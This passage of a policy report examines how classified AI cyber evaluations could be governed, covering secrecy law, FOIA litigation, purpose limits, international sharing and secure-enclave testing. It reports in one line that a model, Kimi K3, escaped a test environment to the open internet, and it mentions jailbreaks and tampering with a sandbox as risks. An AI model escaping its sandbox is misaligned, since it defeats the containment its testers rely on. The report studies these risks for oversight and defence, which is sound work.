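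Even with this separation, NSA operators could find the same flaws themselves with a model the agency had licensed. The separation would matter most for unreleased models, which operators could reach only through the tests. If an audit found that nearly all the flaws from those tests were reported to software makers within weeks, the fear that the agency hoards flaws would be hard to justify. If it found that many had been withheld from them under confidentiality agreements, there would be a strong case for giving the run records to someone else.

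## Legal and procedural safeguards within one country

American, British and EU law all restrict leaks of evaluation data, but far fewer rules govern what an agency does with the data internally or what the public eventually learns. An auditor would need rules on internal use to judge whether the NSA had misused a flaw or a run record. When a record moves from a civilian body to a security agency, different laws apply, and they usually favour secrecy.

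### What US officials may classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classifying information. It was still in force in 2025, though a president can replace it without Congress. EO 14409 calls for a "classified" benchmark but contains no classification rules, so those in EO 13526 apply.

US officials can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and they can describe the damage that disclosure might cause. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods and weaknesses in systems important to national security. A developer's own test results therefore don't become classified just because they are alarming, although the NSA's record of the same test can be classified. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which a separate law restricts regardless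 of who produces it.

One classification decision can cover thousands of files. The NSA would normally write a guide listing the secret facts about its benchmark, and its staff would then classify every log containing any of them.

The order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If 20 of the NSA's 100 tasks were broken, the agency could not lawfully classify that number to avoid embarrassment. But it could classify the list of broken tasks, because the list would reveal what the test contains. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agency was protecting the test or hiding its errors, and officials who classify too much rarely face a penalty. People who lawfully hold the information, such as a developer's cleared employees, can challenge its classification.

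An official who classifies information must also choose a date or event on which the secrecy ends. If no earlier date or event is suitable, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25.

### Disclosure and trade-secret law

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions, and usually only if it also expects the release to cause harm. It must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the agency has to justify it, though judges often defer to agencies on national security.

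A 1959 law gives the NSA extra protection by allowing it to withhold information about its activities even if the information is unclassified and harmless. If CAISI gave the NSA an unclassified table of scores, a requester could still ask CAISI's parent body, NIST, for its copy, but the NSA could probably refuse to release the table if it had the only copy. Even general information about the agency's work can take a lawsuit to obtain. ACLU (2024) describes a suit seeking NSA studies of its own use of AI.

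The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. It does not stop an agency from using the secrets internally. A developer worried that NSA operators will study its safeguards needs a separate promise about how the agency will use its secrets.

### British and EU rules

In Britain, section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that comes from, or relates to, the security bodies it lists, including GCHQ. The exemption has applied since January 2005 and is absolute, so nobody has to weigh secrecy against the public interest. The Act does not cover GCHQ itself, but it does cover the government department that UK AISI belongs to. People can therefore request AISI's records, though the exemption still covers any GCHQ information in them. The NCSC's notes on the security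 design of Zero Energy would be exempt, but working with the NCSC would not by itself make AISI's own scores exempt.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 78 of the EU AI Act has required the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Authorities can request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Under EO 14409, by contrast, developers have to negotiate any purpose limit or deletion rule.

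Article 78 probably does not cover a national intelligence agency that tests a model for its own purposes, because the Act leaves national security to member states. It is also unclear whether the article covers ENISA's tests of Mythos 5, because ENISA received the model after joining Anthropic's voluntary programme.

### The lawsuit over the August framework

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the text of the new testing framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the companies taking part. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought an answer within 20 business days.

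The Office of the National Cyber Director already had 144 overdue Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests, according to its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026). It had only recently proposed its first disclosure rules, and it promised "the fullest possible disclosure" in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). On 17 August the office replied without agreeing to expedite the request or giving a date, and Protect Democracy (2026) appealed the next day.

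Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) excludes the classified benchmark and threshold and asks only for the unclassified rules around them. It relies on a White House official's remark that the administration would not "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The complaint argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of it cannot learn why. It overstates one point by calling the government's 30-day access "exclusive", a word that does not appear in EO 14409.

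On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the identity of the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both schemes. This is probably the September agreement mentioned in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

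On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the office's letter. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information also received the letter and reported the refusal.

| FOIA exemption | What it protects | What the office withheld under it |
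|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | The same records, citing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | The 28 messages |
| 5 | Legal advice, internal deliberation and presidential communications | The framework and a draft of the executive order |

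The claim about commercial information is probably the strongest, because the office derived the list of partners from companies' confidential customer lists. The classification claim is harder to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The framework may already have been classified when he spoke. If officials classified it after the request arrived, Executive Order 13526 required a senior official to direct the classification of that individual document.

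The 2015 law protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, and a framework written by officials does not obviously qualify. The law was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Its expiry would not open these records to the public, because the law continues to protect information the government obtained under it before that date.

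The claim about internal deliberation also looks weak because the White House has called the framework complete, although the privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these questions.

After 12 weeks, the public had learned the framework's title, length and date, and that officials had cleared trusted partners in messages to AI companies. It had not learned any of the rules, and the list of withheld records contained no terms for joining Gold Eagle.

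Protect Democracy had asked for records that should be relatively easy to release. A request for the NSA's run records would face stronger secrecy claims and the agency's special protection. Disclosure law can force officials to list what they are withholding and defend their reasons to a judge, but it is too slow to inform anyone deciding whether to use a new model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that, for now, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that it took place.

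### Purpose limits

A purpose limit could stop the NSA from using safety test results to plan a cyber operation. The withheld framework may contain one, because it was supposed to set out conditions on use and nondisclosure, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

A clause allowing use for "national security purposes" would permit almost anything the NSA does. A useful clause would allow the agency to measure capabilities, test safeguards and warn software makers, but forbid it to use the model or its run records in operations, or to train other models on them.

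The developer could enforce the clause by ceasing to supply models, or by suing if it had a binding contract. But it would rarely learn of a breach on a classified network, so the clause also needs an inspector who can look for breaches. Even with an inspector, enforcement cannot erase an analyst's knowledge of a technique learned from a run record.

### Access lists, logs and deletion dates

An agency can limit casual browsing by listing the people who may open each kind of file, and it can keep a log of who opened what. Together, the list and the log can reveal when someone has used files for a purpose that isn't allowed. In 2023 the US government released a court opinion finding that the FBI had misused a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times. Logs let reviewers find and count the misuse, though they had not prevented it.

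The agency's security staff can enforce the access list, provided someone outside the evaluation team reads the access log. The controls fail if too many people have broad access or an administrator can bypass them. After Edward Snowden copied NSA files in 2013, officials said they might never know everything he had taken.

Deleting data protects it from theft and from officials who might later find new uses for it. A sensible agreement would set a separate deadline for each kind of data. The agency would return or delete the developer's notes and any copy of the model soon after testing, but keep the run records until reviewers had checked the score and any dispute was over.

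Federal agencies cannot destroy official records without a schedule approved by the National Archives, so an agency may be unable to meet a deletion date in a contract unless it arranges the schedule in advance. Copies also often remain in backups after deletion, so the inspector should check those too.

### Protecting developers' secrets

Developers will share design details only if they trust the agency to keep those details from competitors. An agreement can list the protected items, and criminal law and contract claims can deter leaks. If someone requests the records under FOIA, agencies normally have to notify the company before releasing confidential business information, which gives the company time to object.

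A company could overuse this protection by marking everything confidential, including the finding that a tester got past its safeguards. That finding is embarrassing, but the government can usually describe it without revealing how the safeguards work. Exemption 4 covers information obtained from a company, so it generally does not cover a score the government produced itself. The agreement should have the company mark specific passages and give the agency the final decision on the rest.

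### Public summaries and review dates

The simplest way to separate publishable results from those too dangerous to publish is to write two documents. A public summary could give the score, the number of runs, the test conditions and known faults in the test, and a classified annex could hold the details. Congress could require both, but unless the law listed what they must contain, an agency could comply with a page of generalities.

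The GAO's report on its covert chatbot tests, released on 18 November, shows that such a summary can contain real findings without describing the methods used.

A dated review suits information that becomes less dangerous over time. The usual ten-year default is too long for most findings about a closed model's cyber capabilities. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so ten years is about 17 to 30 times the lag. Officials could instead end the secrecy when an open-weight model completes the same tasks, and set a fixed end date in case nobody runs the comparison.

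Anyone can ask for a review of a classified document and appeal the decision to an interagency panel. These reviews can take years, so the agency should also schedule its own reviews. Another office should have to approve any extension of the classification, because a review date would achieve little if the team that classified the finding could extend it alone.

### Reports to Congress

Legislators can read material that the public cannot, and they control the agency's budget. US intelligence agencies must already keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Officials might argue that testing an American company's model is not such an activity. Legislators could avoid that argument by specifically requiring agencies to give the committees an annual count of models tested, models designated and breaches of purpose limits.

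Legislators may soon have more power to demand answers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January, whereas the senators who wrote to the administration in August could only request answers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks to security and infrastructure.

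A senator who learns in a secret briefing that a test was badly designed may be unable to warn the public, and few staff members have both the clearance and the expertise to spot such a flaw. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, but the prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its published reports.

### Inspectors general and cleared reviewers

The NSA's inspector general can examine classified logs, interview staff and report problems to Congress, which makes the office the most practical enforcer of purpose limits, access lists and deletion dates. The office can recommend changes but cannot order them, and its independence depends partly on the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

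Inspectors can track a file through an agency, but they may not be able to judge the quality of a cyber test. That requires outside specialists with security clearance, who could review the NSA's tests or, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, run the tests themselves. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government could solve the clearance problem, since it issues the clearances.

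The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body, is a useful precedent for a panel of AI reviewers. Its members had access to secret files, and in 2014 it published detailed reports on NSA surveillance. But in January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without enough members to act officially. Fixed terms, secure funding and a right to publish at least a short verdict would make an AI panel harder to silence, though the board's experience suggests that fixed terms alone are not enough.

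### A developer's right to contest a finding

A developer should see the main findings before the agency makes them final, since it may know that a software error caused a test to fail or that the testers used an outdated version of its model. The GAO let the four chatbot companies respond in writing. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between products. Knowing these limits, readers could judge the findings more accurately.

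The NSA could follow the same practice, but it should also have someone outside the evaluation team decide any dispute. The developer's cleared employees could read the classified evidence. A small company with no cleared employees would need an unclassified explanation, because otherwise it would have to dispute evidence it could not see.

American courts have required something similar when the government takes away property. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. An appeals court held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. A developer would find it harder to make that argument against a designation under EO 14409, which imposes no duties.

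The bill Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would generally require the developer to follow its recommendations before deployment. A mistaken finding could then delay a product or force changes to it. The developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so the bill would need a short, separate timetable for disputes. Without one, either side could benefit from prolonging a dispute.

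### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix inside an agency

These safeguards mostly protect test data and findings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers the risks of giving outside evaluators access to the model itself. Its Access–Risk Matrix, which RUSI developed through workshops with engineers, evaluators and policy experts, compares six kinds of access with seven security risks and gives each of the 42 combinations an indicative severity rating.

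The matrix allows controls to vary with the level of access, so an evaluator who only types questions needs fewer controls than one who can reach the model's weights. The risks are matched with technical, procedural and contractual measures, and each measure is assigned to the developer, the evaluator or both.

Google supported the project, and its scope excludes evaluations by government regulators. The principles behind its controls can still be applied to an agency:

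| RUSI's risk | What could happen inside an agency | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights from a government computer | Test on the developer's servers where possible |
| Capability reconstruction | A contractor trains another model on saved outputs | Keep only the outputs needed to check the result |
| Model manipulation | A tester alters the model or its safeguards | Allow changes only when a test requires them |
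| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A working jailbreak reaches another team | Share it only with people fixing the safeguard |
| Accidental exposure | Run records end up in a widely used database | Store them separately, with a named access list |
| Credential compromise | An intruder uses a tester's login | Assume intruders will get in, and monitor for unusual use |
| Access persistence | A tester's account still works after the test | Close every account on a fixed date |

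The biggest difference between an outside evaluator and the NSA concerns what RUSI calls weaponisation, meaning harmful use of what someone obtained through a test. With an outside evaluator, this would normally follow a breach of security or contract. At the NSA, a superior might authorise it as part of a cyber operation. The agency would therefore need a limit on the purposes for which the data may be used, and its own operators must not be able to override that limit. Passwords and locked rooms would not prevent this kind of misuse, because the people using the data would be authorised to access it.

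Enforcement would also differ. A developer can withdraw an outside evaluator's access and sometimes audit its computers, but it is unlikely to be allowed to audit the NSA's. An inspector general or cleared reviewer would have to do some of the checking that RUSI assigns to the developer.

### An illustration: releasing the 1,000-record evaluation

The invented evaluation from the start of this report produced 1,000 run records, a 43% score and four previously unknown software flaws. Suppose the NSA received the model on 1 March 2027, and the developer planned to give it to trusted partners on 31 March and release it publicly on 30 April. The table illustrates how the safeguards could work together. No agency is known to follow this schedule.

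| Item | Who sees it, and when | What is eventually published |
|---|---|---|
| 43% score and test conditions | Developer and CAISI by 24 March; congressional committees by 31 March | Both, with the uncertainty, on 30 April |
| Results for each of the 100 tasks | Developer, CAISI and cleared reviewers by 24 March | The overall spread on 30 April; the rest after a review |
| 1,000 run records | Named evaluators from 1 March; reviewers and the inspector general can read them on NSA premises | The number of runs on 30 April; redacted examples after a review |
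| Four software flaws | Each software maker as soon as testers confirm the flaw, unless the Vulnerabilities Equities Process delays disclosure | Technical details once most users have had time to install a patch |
| 100 tasks and the scoring code | Cleared reviewers before 1 March | Retired tasks that contain no secret techniques |
| Developer's notes on its safeguards | Named evaluators until 31 March, when the NSA returns or deletes them | Nothing without the developer's consent |
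| Access to the model | Named evaluators until 31 March, unless both sides agree to more tests | The dates and type of access on 30 April |
| Log of who opened the files | Inspector general at any time | An annual count of users and breaches |

The developer would have from 24 to 31 March to contest the finding. A week is short, but it is long enough to report that a tool was broken or that the wrong model version was tested. If the dispute continued, the public summary could include the developer's reply.

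The published score should include its uncertainty. With each task as the unit of analysis, the standard error was about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 51%. If the threshold for a covered model were 50%, readers could see that the score was too close to the threshold to show whether the model met it.

The detailed task results and run records would come up for review when an open-weight model matched the 43% score, or on 1 March 2028 at the latest. The NSA could still withhold any of the 430 records of successful attacks that revealed a classified technique or an unpatched flaw, but it would have to explain why to an official outside the evaluation team and set another review date.

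The developer might cancel the public release on 29 April and keep the model for its own staff. If publication depended only on release, the NSA could withhold the score indefinitely. A better rule would require the summary on the release date or six months after testing began, whichever came first. The public would learn by 1 September that the company had a model with this level of hacking ability, even if nobody outside the company could buy it.

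## How states could share data without giving it away

An American inspector general can trace a run record through the NSA but has no authority over a copy that the United States has sent to Britain. Governments that exchange secrets rely on a simpler safeguard called originator control, which requires the recipient to get the supplier's consent before passing information on.

### Originator control

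If the NSA gives UK AISI a run record, UK AISI has to ask the NSA before showing it to the French institute. The NSA may in turn need the developer's consent if the record contains company secrets. A summary based on the record normally carries the same restriction, so a report that draws on files from three governments needs consent from all three.

No court enforces the rule between states. A supplier that thinks an ally has been careless can stop sharing information, as British police did for about a day in May 2017 after evidence from the Manchester Arena bombing leaked to American newspapers. The threat of being cut off works best on a recipient that needs a steady supply, and Britain needs access to each new American model.

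Originator control can also obstruct the recipient's own courts and parliament. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs about American treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The foreign secretary had objected that the United States had supplied the information in confidence. Parliament then passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which largely stops courts from ordering such disclosures. A British committee investigating a faulty NSA test could face the same objection.

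The rule suits a working jailbreak, which few people need to see, but not a software flaw, because an originator such as the NSA could refuse to let an ally warn the software's maker. Originators could solve this by consenting to such warnings in advance, as part of an exchange agreement.

### What the network of institutes shares

Civilian testers meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States; China is not a member. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The new name reflects a shift towards measurement science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain is coordinating the network in 2026.

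Members have run joint tests to improve their methods. The second exercise dealt with testing models in different languages, according to Japan AISI. The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

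In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under one of its recommendations, two states that want to compare scores should always grade answers by the same criteria but may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is.

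The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards or studies of uplift, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing AI agents. It therefore omits much of the work security agencies care about most. Members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion article from Canada's industry department (ISED), comes closer to a rule on who sees what. It distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, including governments and members of the network, could receive more sensitive material under controls, such as a secure report on how a jailbreak works. Developers may need the full details of any weakness to fix it. The article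 recommends openness as the default, but its recommendations are not binding.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, applied a similar idea to the network itself. She would have Britain and the United States share testing standards and software by default, and decide case by case on detailed methods and on results for released models. They would not routinely share pre-release results, though they might give them to a trusted ally. Her main worry is that developers would stop cooperating if their secrets spread. This is realistic while cooperation is voluntary, but her proposal would usually leave other states without the early results they most want.

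The American institute, CAISI (2026), wrote in February that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. On the published evidence, the network is good at sharing methods but has shared few sensitive findings.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Two of its members, the British and American institutes, went further in July 2026. A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, they jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on ExploitBench, the public test based on 41 browser flaws, and The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

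| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model gained the power to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

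The number of completed attacks is weak evidence by itself. One success in ten gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%, which overlaps with the interval of 31% to 83% for six in ten. The average number of steps and the browser results are stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was behind.

The institutes also disclosed that Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. They had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

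This was an unusually easy case for sharing because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, and neither government had to protect one of its own developers. The assessment doesn't specify which institute ran which test, or whether either gave the other its run records. It shows that two governments can agree quickly on a public finding about a third country's model. It is much less clear whether they could do so for an unreleased American model, when an American developer and the White House would both be entitled to object.

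### Three treaty bodies

Arms-control organisations have handled states' secrets for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stores. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions.

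| Body | Who holds the data | Who sees it | What can follow a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The agency, though especially sensitive designs can stay in the state | Staff who need it; its board of governments receives what it needs to judge compliance | Discipline for staff; the state may cooperate less |
| OPCW | Its secretariat in The Hague | Staff who need it; member states receive one another's routine declarations in confidence | The director-general investigates; a special commission can hear disputes with states |
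| CTBTO | Its data centre in Vienna, while states can keep copies | All member states; researchers who sign a contract | It can end a researcher's access |

The IAEA's 1972 model agreement is a useful precedent for sharing run records. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises, provided that they can come back and look again. An allied reviewer could likewise read the NSA's run records on the NSA's premises, without taking a copy home. Circulating documents widely risks leaks. Journalists often obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran within hours of the agency sending them to member states.

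OPCW inspectors work under "managed access", which allows the host to cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. The organisation also sends samples to at least two laboratories, which must pass regular accuracy tests. Governments could similarly have two institutes score the same run records separately before anyone relied on the result.

Secrets held by the OPCW in The Hague are still at risk. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into its wireless network from a car parked nearby. In 2020, an inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over an investigation in Syria. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the organisation is not liable for its staff's breaches, so a company whose secrets leak may have nobody to sue, and AI developers would probably want better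 terms.

The CTBTO is the most open of the three. It sends member states both the raw measurements and its own analysis, and leaves them to judge whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. Researchers can use the data to study subjects such as earthquakes and whales. The treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it, but the organization has shared data for more than two decades. States can therefore start sharing before they agree on binding rules.

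States can also stop sharing data. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting data. Russia said that supplying it was voluntary.

Someone might learn how to repeat a successful cyber attack from its log, but nobody can learn to build a bomb from an earthquake recording. The CTBTO's openness therefore suits scores and test conditions, and the IAEA's reading-room approach suits run records.

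### Would states accept an international holder?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models and then agree on safeguards. Eventually the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. To encourage states to join, exporters would sell advanced AI chips only to countries whose rules the agency had certified.

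Belfield thinks the nuclear comparison works because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Some steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for tracking chips but a weaker one for tracking evaluation data, because a run record is easy to copy and an inspector cannot count the copies.

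Another plan is for mid-sized states to build frontier models together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that these countries could pool computers, researchers and data. The countries would then be the originator for at least one advanced model and could set the terms for sharing its test results. The plan would be expensive, since the paper's projected cost of a leading computer cluster rises from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. The partners would still need Washington's help to learn what unreleased American models could do.

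The United States has the most to lose from giving its files to an international agency. The agency's staff would come from many countries, other governments would vote on who could see the data, and foreign spies would have a new target. American developers might also supply fewer models if they expected records of the models' weaknesses to reach an international archive.

Other states have reason to worry about American influence. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. China or Iran would remember this if an AI agency depended on American testers and cloud companies.

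States would find a registry easier to accept than an archive. For each test, it could record the date, the tester, the model, the score and a digital fingerprint of the test materials, while the files stayed with whoever made them. Someone who stole the registry would gain little, and a tester could not change the test afterwards without detection. Some governments would still object, because even a registry entry can reveal that a secret model exists. They could register only the fingerprint at first and add the rest later.

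### Testing without handing anything over

A registry can hold test results, but running a test normally means that either the developer hands over a copy of the model or the tester sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) proposes using cryptography and special hardware to protect both sides. "Necessary" is too strong, because UK AISI has found serious weaknesses through ordinary cooperation with developers. But there is a good case for such protection when the tester is a foreign government with secret questions.

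Sometimes only one side's data has to stay where it is. In medicine, a platform called MedPerf sends models to hospitals and tests them there on patient records, so the records stay in the hospital. This is enough if the hospital is allowed to hold the model. If the model is also secret, neither side can safely host the test without further protection.

One such protection is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in its memory, and it signs a report identifying the software that is running. Each side checks this report, a process called attestation, before sending in its model or questions.

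Attestation is useful only if both sides know what the software does. Ideally, outsiders can read the source code, rebuild the program and confirm that their version matches the one in the attestation report. Developers may want to hide part of the code that runs their model, and they can do so if the system confirms that the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

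#### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial, the first between organisations. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for private computation, worked with Anthropic and UK AISI on the trial. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, preparing and approving the work.

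In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. The non-profit evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased questions from the benchmark group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

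The term "frontier-class" overstates the model tested, a lightweight 2025 model that ran on one Nvidia chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak details of a model's design. Neither trial shows that the method would work for Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The extra computing time looks small. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but they cite Nvidia for this figure and report no measurement of their own. They regard legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, but do not say how much these cost.

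The 2026 trial also had gaps in its security. Google's engineers could not replace all the proprietary code with open code, so the testers could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system either. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. A user of an enclave normally trusts the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not to collude, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Two states would do better to use a cloud that neither controls.

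Governments would find it harder to avoid American hardware. Both trials used Nvidia chips alongside processor technology from AMD or Intel. A government that wanted to hide its questions from the NSA would therefore have to trust companies subject to American law.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can also defeat the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports on a system that used AMD and Nvidia enclaves to process private messages. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of which might have let an attacker bypass the privacy protections. They could find these problems because Meta, WhatsApp's owner, allowed an outside audit, and states should insist on a similar one before putting anything valuable inside an enclave.

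#### Cyber tests are harder

Google recommends the method for cyber tests and for tests by governments, but its trial used written prompts. A cyber test such as The Last Ones needs a simulated network, attack tools and a model that acts for hours, all of which would have to run inside the sealed environment. The model might also attack the environment itself. According to a letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Kimi K3 escaped from a third party's test environment in August and reached the open internet.

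Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop if a model tampered with its surroundings, because the software would no longer match the attestation report. It is too early to rely on this. By their description, the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, so it might miss a change the model made later.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March to develop ways of testing AI when the model, data or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons (CAISI, 2026). CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The examples in its announcement concern effects on work and productivity, and the announcement includes no tests or results.

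#### Computing on encrypted data

Other methods do not depend on trusting a chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. Both are slow for large models.

A 2023 paper on PUMA, a multi-party system, reports that it took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a small model. At that speed, the 73.1 million tokens in a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy would take nearly 700 years. The comparison is rough because newer methods are faster and a model can read many tokens at once, but frontier models are far larger than LLaMA-7B. No known evaluation of a frontier model has used either method throughout. For now, secure hardware is the only realistic way to keep both a large model and the test questions secret.

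### One exchange, step by step

Suppose State A wants to test a model from State B on its own set of 200 cyber tasks. A wants to keep the tasks secret, B wants to keep the model secret, and B also worries that A might change the tasks after seeing the result.

They can deal with the last worry by using a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. State A puts its tasks, answer keys and scoring rules into one file, $T$, and joins it to a long random number, $r$. It then calculates

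$$C=H(r\,\|\,T)$$

where $H$ is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and $\|$ means "joined to". State A publishes $C$ and keeps $r$ and $T$ secret.

The random number $r$ prevents guessing. If State B had obtained 20 yes-or-no questions but not the answer key, there would be 1,048,576 possible keys. Without $r$, B could hash the file with each possible key within minutes and see which hash matched.

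The exchange could then run as follows:

1. On 1 March 2027, State A publishes $C$. The two states agree on an auditor, on five runs per task and on what may leave the sealed environment.
2. On 8 March, both sides inspect the enclave's software and check its attestation report.
3. State A sends in $r$ and $T$, and State B sends in its model, both encrypted. The software recalculates the hash and refuses to start unless it equals $C$.
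4. The model makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 620. The enclave releases a signed statement containing $C$, the score of 62% and the number of runs.
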